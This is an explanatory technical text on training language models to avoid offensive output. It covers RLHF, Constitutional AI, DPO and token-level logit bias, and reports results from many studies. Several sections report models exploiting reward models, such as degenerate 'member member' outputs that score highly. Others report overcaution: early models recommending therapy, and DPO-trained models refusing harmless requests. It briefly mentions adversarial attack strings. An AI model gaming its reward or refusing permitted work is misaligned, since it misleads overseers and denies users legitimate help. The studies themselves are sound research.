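Anthropic's assistant from the same year is a better test because its developers collected comparisons specifically about harm. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of conversations. One was about helpfulness. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the crowdworker picked the more harmful one. The reward model then learned to score that reply lower.

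Bai and colleagues trained some models on the helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers could provoke harmful replies far more easily from the models trained only for helpfulness. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful. The two groups went through the same kind of training, so the difference most likely comes from what the comparisons were about. The same explanation fits InstructGPT, whose contractors put helpfulness first.

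These results are limited evidence about offensive language because the crowdworkers judged all kinds of harm together. An improvement could come from refusing to plan robberies as well as from fewer insults. Bai and colleagues also measured how positively the models wrote about different races and religions. RLHF made the text more positive about every group but didn't remove the differences between groups. The early models also overdid harmlessness, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

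Asking for the *more* harmful reply also left the data with plenty of examples of what the model shouldn't write, but few of really good answers to abusive users. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply in future.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. Anthropic released the workers' comparisons, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that developers have used them to train more than 200 models. A fairly small group of people has therefore influenced what many other developers' models treat as offensive.

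### Feedback from written principles

Collecting such comparisons means paying people to provoke a model into abuse and then read it. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about this and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's next method, which replaces the human judgements about harm with an AI model's. People write a short list of principles, and the model applies them.

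The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer based on one of the principles, and then rewrites it. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers in place of human demonstrations. In the second stage, the model writes two replies to each prompt, and a model acting as judge picks the better one according to a principle. For the angry customer, the principle might be to choose the less insulting reply. The developers train the reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. In the 2022 version, people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

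An AI judge can label far more pairs than a team of contractors, and developers who change their minds about a rule can rewrite it and have the judge label everything again. People can also inspect the rules, unlike the private opinions of 40 contractors.

The main risk is that a single judge makes the same mistake every time, whereas some individual errors cancel out when many people label comparisons. If the judge confuses use with mention, as GPT-4 sometimes did in tests by Gligorić and colleagues, the new model will learn to avoid quoting abuse even when condemning it. A principle that explicitly allowed quotation might help, if the judge applied it correctly.

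Companies publish much less about how they train their current models. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 5 refers to a written constitution with hard constraints that the model must follow. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on a model from April 2026, describes substantial training after pretraining that was "aligned with Claude's constitution".

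So OpenAI still used reinforcement learning in 2026, and Anthropic still used written principles. These statements don't show how much of the grading is done by people and how much by models, or whether the companies still use the KL penalty in its 2022 form. The experiments on InstructGPT and Anthropic's first assistant explain how RLHF works, but their toxicity figures don't indicate how often a current assistant is offensive.

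### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model only approximates people's preferences. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of any text the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to continue the words "This man is a" with up to two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and there was no KL penalty. By the end of training, typical continuations were "member member" and "contributor contributor", which are inoffensive and earned a high reward but don't finish the sentence sensibly. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with a strong KL penalty, the model wrote continuations like "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". With a large β, "member member" incurs a large penalty because the reference model would almost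 never write it.

Exploitation of the reward model is harder to spot when the text looks normal. Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained language models against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. From then on, part of the apparent improvement came from quirks of the first reward model that the second didn't share. Larger reward models were less prone to this exploitation than smaller ones. The check can miss some exploitation, because both reward models were trained on judgements from the same crowdworkers and may share some errors.

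The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Bai and colleagues set β at only 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. They suggest it may have been unnecessary. To address the problem, about once a week they had crowdworkers compare replies from the latest models and trained a new reward model on data that included these comparisons. The new comparisons covered the high-scoring replies where the old reward model had been least reliable. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the refreshed data. That test covered only helpfulness, but the same reasoning should apply to harm.

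A reward model that penalises swearing but misses polite insults is especially hard to correct, because collecting new comparisons helps only if the people or models making them detect those insults.

### Why rare abuse survives training

During reinforcement learning, the language model learns from replies it writes itself. However accurate the reward model is, training directly reduces the probability of an abusive reply only when the language model writes one, which happens less and less often as training succeeds.

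Training has less direct effect on abusive replies as they become rarer. Suppose the program draws 500 replies at each step. If one reply in 100 is abusive, each step contains about five, and training can reduce their probability quickly. At a rate of one in 100,000, an abusive reply appears about once every 200 steps. At one in a million, one appears about every 2,000 steps, so training rarely has the chance to reduce the probability directly. The probability can still fall indirectly, because making other replies more probable makes abusive ones less probable, or because the model generalises from similar bad replies. A service that writes a billion replies at a rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000 abusive ones.

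This limit would leave a little rudeness even with no KL penalty, because training runs out of examples. In the worked example, by contrast, a little remained because removing it would have increased the penalty more than the reward.

Making the penalty for bad replies harsher doesn't solve the problem, since the model still has to write one before the penalty applies. Zhao and colleagues designed a method called RePULSe to find the bad replies deliberately. It trains a second language model alongside the main one, with the job of writing replies that score badly but that the main model might still write. The target for this second model is

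$$\sigma(y|x) \propto \pi(y|x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}$$

where *c* is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour low rewards. This resembles the ideal solution of RLHF with the sign of the reward reversed. In the customer example with β = 0.5, the trained model is rude about 0.5% of the time. With *c* = 5, the target distribution is rude 99% of the time. The program can then see as many rude replies as it needs. At each step it does ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's own replies, and it also directly lowers the main model's probability of writing the bad replies that the second model found.

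Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on the "This man is a" task without a KL penalty. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because outputs were at most two tokens long, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods, including PPO, cut that probability quickly at first but then barely reduced it further. With RePULSe, it kept falling throughout training and ended much lower. Average reward was nearly the same for all the methods, so comparing averages would not show that one model was much less likely to swear than another.

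This shows that the sampling problem is real, but the test covered only two tokens after a single prompt, which is a very simple setting, and a list of swear words can't detect implied abuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran larger experiments on two chat models, with 135 million and about 1 billion weights. They used a KL penalty and 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some designed to draw out harmful replies. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad replies, with the clearest gains where that rate was already low. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with strings of characters optimised to produce a harmful reply, although that test used only ten prompts. A reply counted as very bad if the reward model gave it a very low score, so the rate left out harmful replies that the reward model scored too highly.

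RePULSe roughly doubles the computation at each step because both models have to write replies. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates to the main model. It did better mainly where ordinary training had almost stopped improving. With weaker KL penalties, where longer training could still help a lot, the ordinary methods did much better with their extra updates. These results don't show whether the method would be worthwhile on a leading model, which has hundreds of times more weights and may write abuse so rarely that the second model has little to learn from. The second model is also a hazard, since its purpose is to write harmful text and someone could steal or leak it.

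*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps the usual RLHF set-up but trains the model mainly on its worst replies. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, so many excellent replies can make up for a few vile ones. This method instead aims to raise the average reward of the worst share of replies, a quantity known in finance as conditional value at risk. With a batch of 100 replies and the share set at 40%, the program would eventually discard the 60 best-scoring replies and learn only from the other 40. It starts with the full batch and shrinks it gradually, because a model trained only on failures early on may never learn what a good reply looks like.

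Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, using openings from RealToxicityPrompts and from a Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They scored continuations of the most toxic openings with a classifier on which higher numbers mean less toxic text:

| Training | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | 2.06 | 2.83 |

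Ordinary RLHF accounts for most of the improvement, and risk-averse training adds a smaller but consistent gain. Risk-averse training also made the text slightly less fluent. On a separate task, writing positive film reviews, perplexity rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with the risk-averse version.

Risk-averse training makes better use of the bad replies a model already writes but, unlike RePULSe, has no way of producing more of them. That works when the openings are already toxic, as in this test, because the model then writes plenty of abuse to learn from. If a model insults one polite user in a million, the worst 40 replies in a batch of 100 will almost always be harmless ones that scored slightly below the rest.

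## How does direct preference optimisation work, and what does it change inside the model?

DPO skips RLHF's reward model and reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, measuring the change in each reply's probability from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

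### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the ideal solution of RLHF:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the ideal model. Rafailov and colleagues turned this around and asked which reward would make a given model ideal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)$$

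So a reply has a high reward if the ideal model writes it more often than the reference model does. The difficulty is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible reply and far too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the better reply and $y_l$ for the worse one,

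$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

We can check this with the angry customer from the RLHF example. With β = 0.5, the ideal model raised the probability of the polite reply from 0.8 to 0.995 and cut that of the rude one from 0.2 to about 0.005. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are about 0.22 for the polite reply and −3.78 for the rude one. They differ by 4, and multiplying by β gives 2, which equals the difference between the original rewards of +1 and −1.

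To turn the formula into a training method, DPO replaces the ideal model π* with the model in training, π. The loss for each pair is −log *P*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation uses the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, but replaces the rewards with the language model's own log-ratios, log(π/π_ref).

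Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and training brings the log-ratios to +1 for the better reply and −2 for the worse one. The better reply is now 2.7 times as likely as before, and the worse one about a seventh as likely. The loss is −log σ(0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.55.

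Each update pushes the probability of the better reply up and that of the worse one down. The update is weighted by how wrong the model still is about that pair, so it shrinks towards zero once the model strongly favours the better reply. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

### What the shortcut saves and what it loses

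DPO only has to compute the probabilities of existing replies, so it needs neither new replies during training nor a separate model to score them. This makes it about as simple as ordinary fine-tuning, and the published code for the loss is roughly ten lines long. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities once, before training.

A drawback of DPO is that the model gets no feedback on what it currently writes, because the reference model, or some other model, wrote the replies in the pairs before training began. If the model starts producing a new kind of insult halfway through training, an RLHF reward model could give it a low score. In DPO, no pair contains that insult, so the loss doesn't directly discourage it. Developers can collect new replies from the trained model, label them and run DPO again, but this brings back some of the work that DPO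 was meant to avoid.

One advantage of fixed pairs is that DPO can train a model against rare abuse without the model having to generate it first. The dataset can include an insult that the model would write only once in a million replies, as long as somebody has put it there.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarising forum posts and answering questions, with models of up to 6 billion weights. They measured positivity, summary quality and helpfulness. The results were good, but they aren't evidence about offensive text.

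### When both replies become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 differ by 3, as +1 and −2 do, so the loss is again 0.55. But this time both replies have become less likely, including the one training was supposed to encourage.

Suppose the reference model gives the polite reply a probability of 0.3, the rude one 0.1, and all other replies together 0.6.

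| Reply | Reference | Log-ratios +1 and −2 | Log-ratios −1 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Rude | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| All others | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.89 |

In the last column, the model has almost stopped writing this rude reply, but 89% of the time it writes a reply that isn't in the pair. That reply could be another apology or another insult, and the loss would be the same.

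Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred replies "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability moves to replies that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To study it in the simplest possible setting, they trained models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

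Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this shift was benign because the notable gains went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

"No" and "Never" cause a problem because they are so similar. A model represents the text so far as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates each token's logit by combining that vector with the token's own. If each vector were a single number, "No" might be 1, "Never" 2 and "Yes" −1. To favour "No" over "Never", training would push the model's internal number in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. A change of −1 would lower the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raise that of "Yes" by 1. "No" would gain on "Never" as intended,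 but "Yes" would gain the most. Real vectors have many more dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too, but Razin and colleagues identify the same mechanism in their analysis.

They then found the same effect in safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests and used DPO to try to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two replies to each request, and a judge model labelled them so that refusals were preferred to answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals and a reward model chose between them, so the models were mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. The training data didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off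 between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain the drop.

Choosing the pairs more carefully worked best in these experiments. Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal representations of the two replies in each pair were, and kept only the 5% of pairs that differed most. With those pairs, DPO raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term, the ordinary next-token loss on the better reply, also prevented the fall but raised refusals by less. In the table above, the supervised loss would be 0.20 for the first outcome and 2.20 for the second, so training would favour the first. These experiments were about refusing harmful requests, but the same reasoning suggests that pairs for reducing offensive text should contrast a polite reply with an abusive one, not two polite replies or two insults.

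Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight models from different families on a public dataset of safety comparisons. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful replies, even though the probability of preferred replies fell sharply in Gemma-2, the model in which they tracked it. Models trained with DPO also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. The lost probability may have gone largely to refusals in this case, which a test of harmful requests would count as successes.

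Raising β doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In RLHF, β multiplies a penalty that covers everything the model writes, whereas in DPO it only scales the comparison between the two replies in each pair. When Cherednichenko and Klypa varied β on Llama-3.1, it didn't predictably limit how far the model drifted, and at 0.01 the quality of the text collapsed. Their method, Suan, adds a separate penalty for each reply whose probability moves away from the reference model's. In their tests, models trained with Suan were nearly as harmless as those trained with DPO and made fewer unnecessary refusals.

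Other 2026 work still treats displacement as a problem, including *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which calls it critical. The evidence for particular fixes is mixed. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the preferred replies kept most of their probability under DPO with a supervised term, but the experiment did not test DPO without that term for comparison. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on school maths problems, including some that aim to protect the preferred reply. None was significantly better than the original at 1.5 billion weights, although a maths test may miss improvements in safety.

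A model can reach a low loss and still fail completely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the training scores were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The training scores show only which of two given replies has gained more probability. If a refusal's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-ratio is almost +7, but the model will still almost never write it. Developers therefore have to test the replies the model generates itself.

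### Giving the worst abuse more weight

Plain DPO uses only the order of the two replies. A pair that sets a polite answer against a vicious insult counts as much as one that sets it against a slightly curt answer. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, change this by subtracting an offset Δ from the difference inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \Delta\right)$$

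The offset, Δ, is larger when the two replies differ more in quality, and setting it to zero gives plain DPO. In the toxicity experiment, it was the logarithm of the difference between the scores a classifier gave the two replies. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the offset works largely by reducing the influence of pairs with almost equal scores. If the scores differ by 0.9, Δ is −0.11, and if they differ by 0.1, it is −2.30. If both pairs have log-ratios of +1 for the preferred reply and −2 for the other, and β = 0.1, the losses are 0.51 and 0.07, and training pushes almost six times as hard on the pair with the larger score difference.

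Amini and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, with fairly toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They trained models with both methods at six values of β, then plotted each model's average toxicity against its KL divergence from the original. The best models are those that no other model beats on both measures.

With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset version cut toxicity by almost half and produced all the best models, while plain DPO barely reduced toxicity at any β. With 10,000 pairs, the gap narrowed, and the offset version produced 57% of the best models. It is surprising that a thousand extra pairs helped plain DPO so much, so unstable training may partly explain its failure on the smaller datasets.

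The offset requires a score for every reply, from either a classifier or human raters, which makes the method less simple than plain DPO. It also makes the classifier's mistakes matter more. If the classifier rates a veiled insult as harmless, the two replies in the pair will get nearly equal scores, and the pair will hardly affect training.

### What DPO changed inside GPT-2

A model that stops writing abuse may have lost the ability to write it, or may still have the ability but not use it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) investigated this by training GPT-2 medium (about 355 million weights) and comparing its internals before and after.

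Lee and colleagues first needed pairs of replies that differed mainly in toxicity. For the better reply, GPT-2 wrote its most likely continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. For the worse reply, it continued the same sentence while a classifier steered it towards toxic text. This produced 24,576 pairs, although training stopped improving after about 6,000. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO had little effect with 9,000 pairs. The two experiments used different models, but the sharper contrast within Lee and colleagues' pairs probably helped.

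They tested the resulting model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text, and scored its continuations with Perspective. They also measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and how much its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped with the real ones.

| Model | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Overlap with real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
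| GPT-2 after DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

Toxicity fell by more than half, with a small loss of fluency. Some of the improvement may reflect similarities between the classifier used to steer the toxic replies and Perspective, which measured toxicity. The classifier was trained on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and Jigsaw also developed Perspective.

One test opening ended with "she's full of". The original GPT-2 completed it with a swear word, and the trained model wrote "it" instead. The swear word was still among the trained model's top five choices.

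GPT-2 makes a prediction by passing a vector through 24 layers, each with 4,096 of the neurons that Lee and colleagues studied. Each neuron responds to particular patterns in the vector by adding a fixed vector of its own, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors favoured swear words, and others that favoured insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one of these vectors near the end of the calculation lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these vectors do influence what the model writes.

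DPO barely changed those neurons. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons became less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the vector passing through the model away from the patterns that those neurons respond to.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because the method keeps the model close to the reference. The low learning rate and short training may also have contributed, since 6,000 pairs at four per update make only about 1,500 updates.

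### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, that the bypassed neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same 24,576 pairs, and in each model identified the 256 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly in a toxic direction. They then went back to the original model and set only those neurons to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quietening toxic neurons, this change alone should have produced most of the reduction in toxicity.

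| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The scores come from Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with the Perspective scores in the earlier experiment. The toxic neurons accounted for about a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Under a stricter definition, which counted only neurons that directly favoured toxic tokens, they accounted for even less, from 0.4% to 20%.

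The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction, and the others moved towards it, leaving a net reduction. Among those that moved away, neurons pointing in the toxic direction became less active, and neurons pointing the opposite way became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied all the shifts away from the toxic direction into the original models, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. The generated text overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia text.

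This test measures how much DPO's effect on the toxic neurons contributed to the result, not how toxic those neurons can make the text, so it is compatible with the first study's finding that the toxic directions matter. It also represents toxicity with a single direction, although threats, slurs and sexual insults may have different ones. In a first attempt to use several directions in GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found that many neurons pointed towards toxicity according to one direction and away from it according to another.

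The two studies disagree about how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain, but both found that DPO changed the weights very little and suppressed abuse without removing the model's ability to produce it. Unusual prompts or further training can therefore bring the abuse back.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested choosing the preferred replies for DPO with probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. The toxicity rate fell from 0.23 to between 0.14 and 0.15 with probes, and to 0.11 with an ordinary text classifier. After training with ten probes, newly trained probes could still detect toxicity, scoring 0.992 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A developer could therefore go on monitoring the model's internal activity, but would have to accept a smaller reduction in toxic text. The result doesn't prove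 that the model could still write abuse, because a model needs some representation of toxicity to avoid it.

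## What does banning or penalising a fixed list of words achieve?

Token penalisation, unlike RLHF and DPO, does not change the model's weights. In the simplest version, a developer lists unwanted tokens and gives each a negative number, called a logit bias. The program adds that number to the token's logit at every step, whatever the text is about. This adds almost no computation, but when researchers banned a list of words from GPT-2's output, most of the toxic text remained.

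### What the penalty does to the probabilities

Writing $b_i$ for the bias on token *i*, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

Take "The men started to" again, with its three possible next tokens, and suppose the developer wants to stop the model writing "talk".

| Next token | Logit | No bias | Bias of −2 on "talk" | Bias of −100 on "talk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
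| talk | 2 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| leave | 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| fight | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Banning "talk" triples the probability of "fight". The other tokens share the banned token's probability in proportion to what they already had, whether or not they are any better. If the banned token is a slur and the next most likely token is a different insult, that insult gains the most probability.

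A bias of *b* multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, so a bias of −2 cuts them to about a seventh. This lowers a probability of 0.09 to 0.01, but lowers 0.999 only to 0.993, so a token the model is almost certain to write stays almost certain. A bias of −100 multiplies the odds by less than 10⁻⁴³, which effectively bans the token.

### Which models accept a logit bias in 2026

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, still describes a logit-bias setting, which lets a developer send a list of token numbers, each with a bias between −100 and 100. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, documents the same setting.

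The newest commercial models may not accept logit bias. Microsoft's documentation, which covers models up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), lists it among the settings that reasoning models (models that write out hidden working before they answer) do not support. OpenAI's reference page includes GPT-6 models but warns that support for settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra. The guide gives no instruction about logit bias, so a company would have to test whether a model accepts it.

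People who run a model themselves have more options. The popular open library vLLM offers both a logit-bias table and a plain list of bad words, according to its *Sampling Parameters* documentation. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) note that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two programs for running models on one's own computer, also have logit-bias controls.

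### Words are not tokens

Penalties apply to tokens, so a developer has to convert the list of words into a list of tokens. In its guide to the setting, OpenAI bans "time" by penalising two tokens, one with a leading space and one without. The model can still write the word with a capital letter or assemble it from smaller tokens.

A banned word can reappear in another spelling even when no one is trying to get round the ban. Whatever makes a word likely also makes its other spellings likely, so the model tends to produce one of those when the usual spelling is removed. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an account of a word-banning feature for interactive stories, describes asking GPT-3 for the capital of France with penalties on the token " Paris" and also on " par", from which the model could build a lower-case version. GPT-3 answered "France is a country". Blocking more of the variants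 kept the word out but left the model with no good answer.

At that time OpenAI accepted up to 300 biased tokens per request. If every word needs four entries, to cover it with or without a capital and with or without a space, 300 entries cover 75 words, not counting plurals or misspellings. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark by Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) in which models got past bans by changing the spelling slightly or using closely related word forms.

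Banning a word can also block other words, because many words have no token of their own. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning the first token also bans "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. With a list of thousands of phrases, these accidental bans badly damage the writing.

The program could instead wait until the model has written "cat" and then block "atonic". That leaves "cat" free for other sentences, but a model that has already written half the word, as in "The patient was cat", has few sensible ways to continue.

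### The same penalty in every sentence

Even if the ban catches every spelling of a listed word, the model can express the same thought in other words. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a sentence about making soup, where the model might write "saucepan" if the developer penalises "pot". Similarly, a model with a ban on "idiot" can write "moron". The list also doesn't catch abuse that is implied without offensive words.

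Word lists also affect harmless sentences. A ban on "queers" blocks reclaimed and quoted uses too. If the list includes the names of sexual organs, the model can't properly answer a medical question about them. Paech and colleagues warn that lists can suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and recommend that a person review any list before it is used.

Cohen and colleagues work out exactly when a fixed bias is good enough. They start from the ideal solution of RLHF, which reweights whole replies by $e^{r/\beta}$, and show that a program could produce the same distribution by adding a bias to the logits at each step. For each candidate token *y*, the right bias is

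$$b^*(y \mid \text{text so far}) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the original model might finish the reply after choosing *y*. A token that usually leads to abuse has a low average and so gets a low bias. But the average depends on the text so far. A fixed list matches the ideal only if the differences between the tokens' biases are the same after every possible text. (Adding one constant to all the biases changes nothing, because softmax cancels it.)

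Offensive words don't meet this condition. Suppose the ideal bias on "queers", relative to the other tokens, is −5 when the model is writing abuse and 0 when it is quoting a witness. Any fixed bias is off by at least 2.5 in one of the two cases.

Cohen and colleagues also tested a fixed bias with a separate learned value for every token, though on mathematics rather than offensive text. When the goal was shorter answers without loss of accuracy, the bias cut Llama-3.1-8B's average answer from 941 tokens to 864, while reinforcement learning that changed the weights cut it to 466. The rewards weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the theory. The bias could make the model more likely to stop sooner, but it couldn't distinguish a necessary step from padding.

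### The GPT-2 experiment

Gehman and colleagues tried two penalties of this kind on GPT-2. One was a word filter, which set the probability of every word on a public list of profanity and slurs to zero.

The other method, vocabulary shifting, replaces the hand-written list with learned values. Gehman and colleagues used documents labelled toxic or non-toxic to learn two numbers for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, one for its association with each kind of text. During writing, the program adds

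$$b_i = \beta \, (w_i \cdot t)$$

to each logit. Here $w_i$ holds the token's two numbers, *t* encodes the direction from toxic to non-toxic, and β sets the strength (it has no connection with the β in RLHF). They used a β of 3. If the learned numbers for a mild insult combine to −0.5, the bias is −1.5 and the odds of that token fall to 22% of what they were. Every token gets some adjustment this way, including words that nobody would think to ban.

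The table gives the toxicity probability, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. In the last column, the model wrote without an opening to continue.

| Method | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

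The filter stopped GPT-2 from writing the listed words, but the number of innocent openings that led to toxic text fell by only about a tenth. Some of this text probably never depended on the listed words. In other cases, GPT-2 may have replaced a banned word with a different insult. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the hostility was mostly in what the sentence expressed rather than in particular words.

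The measure may understate the filter's effect, because an opening that drew five toxic continuations before the ban and one afterwards counts as toxic both times. But Gehman and colleagues point out that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swear words and slurs, so removing those words should have improved the Perspective scores more than it improved the text.

Vocabulary shifting did somewhat better than the filter on non-toxic openings, but slightly worse when there was no opening. Its learned values may also carry over the detector's mistakes. Detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man", so a program trained on their labels could penalise the word "gay".

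Further training on clean text worked much better than either penalty, probably because it made whole hostile sentences less likely, including their opening words. But changing the weights isn't enough by itself. Gehman and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 on documents that each began with a toxic or non-toxic label, and put the non-toxic label before every opening. This version scored 0.44, no better than the word filter.

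### Backtracking

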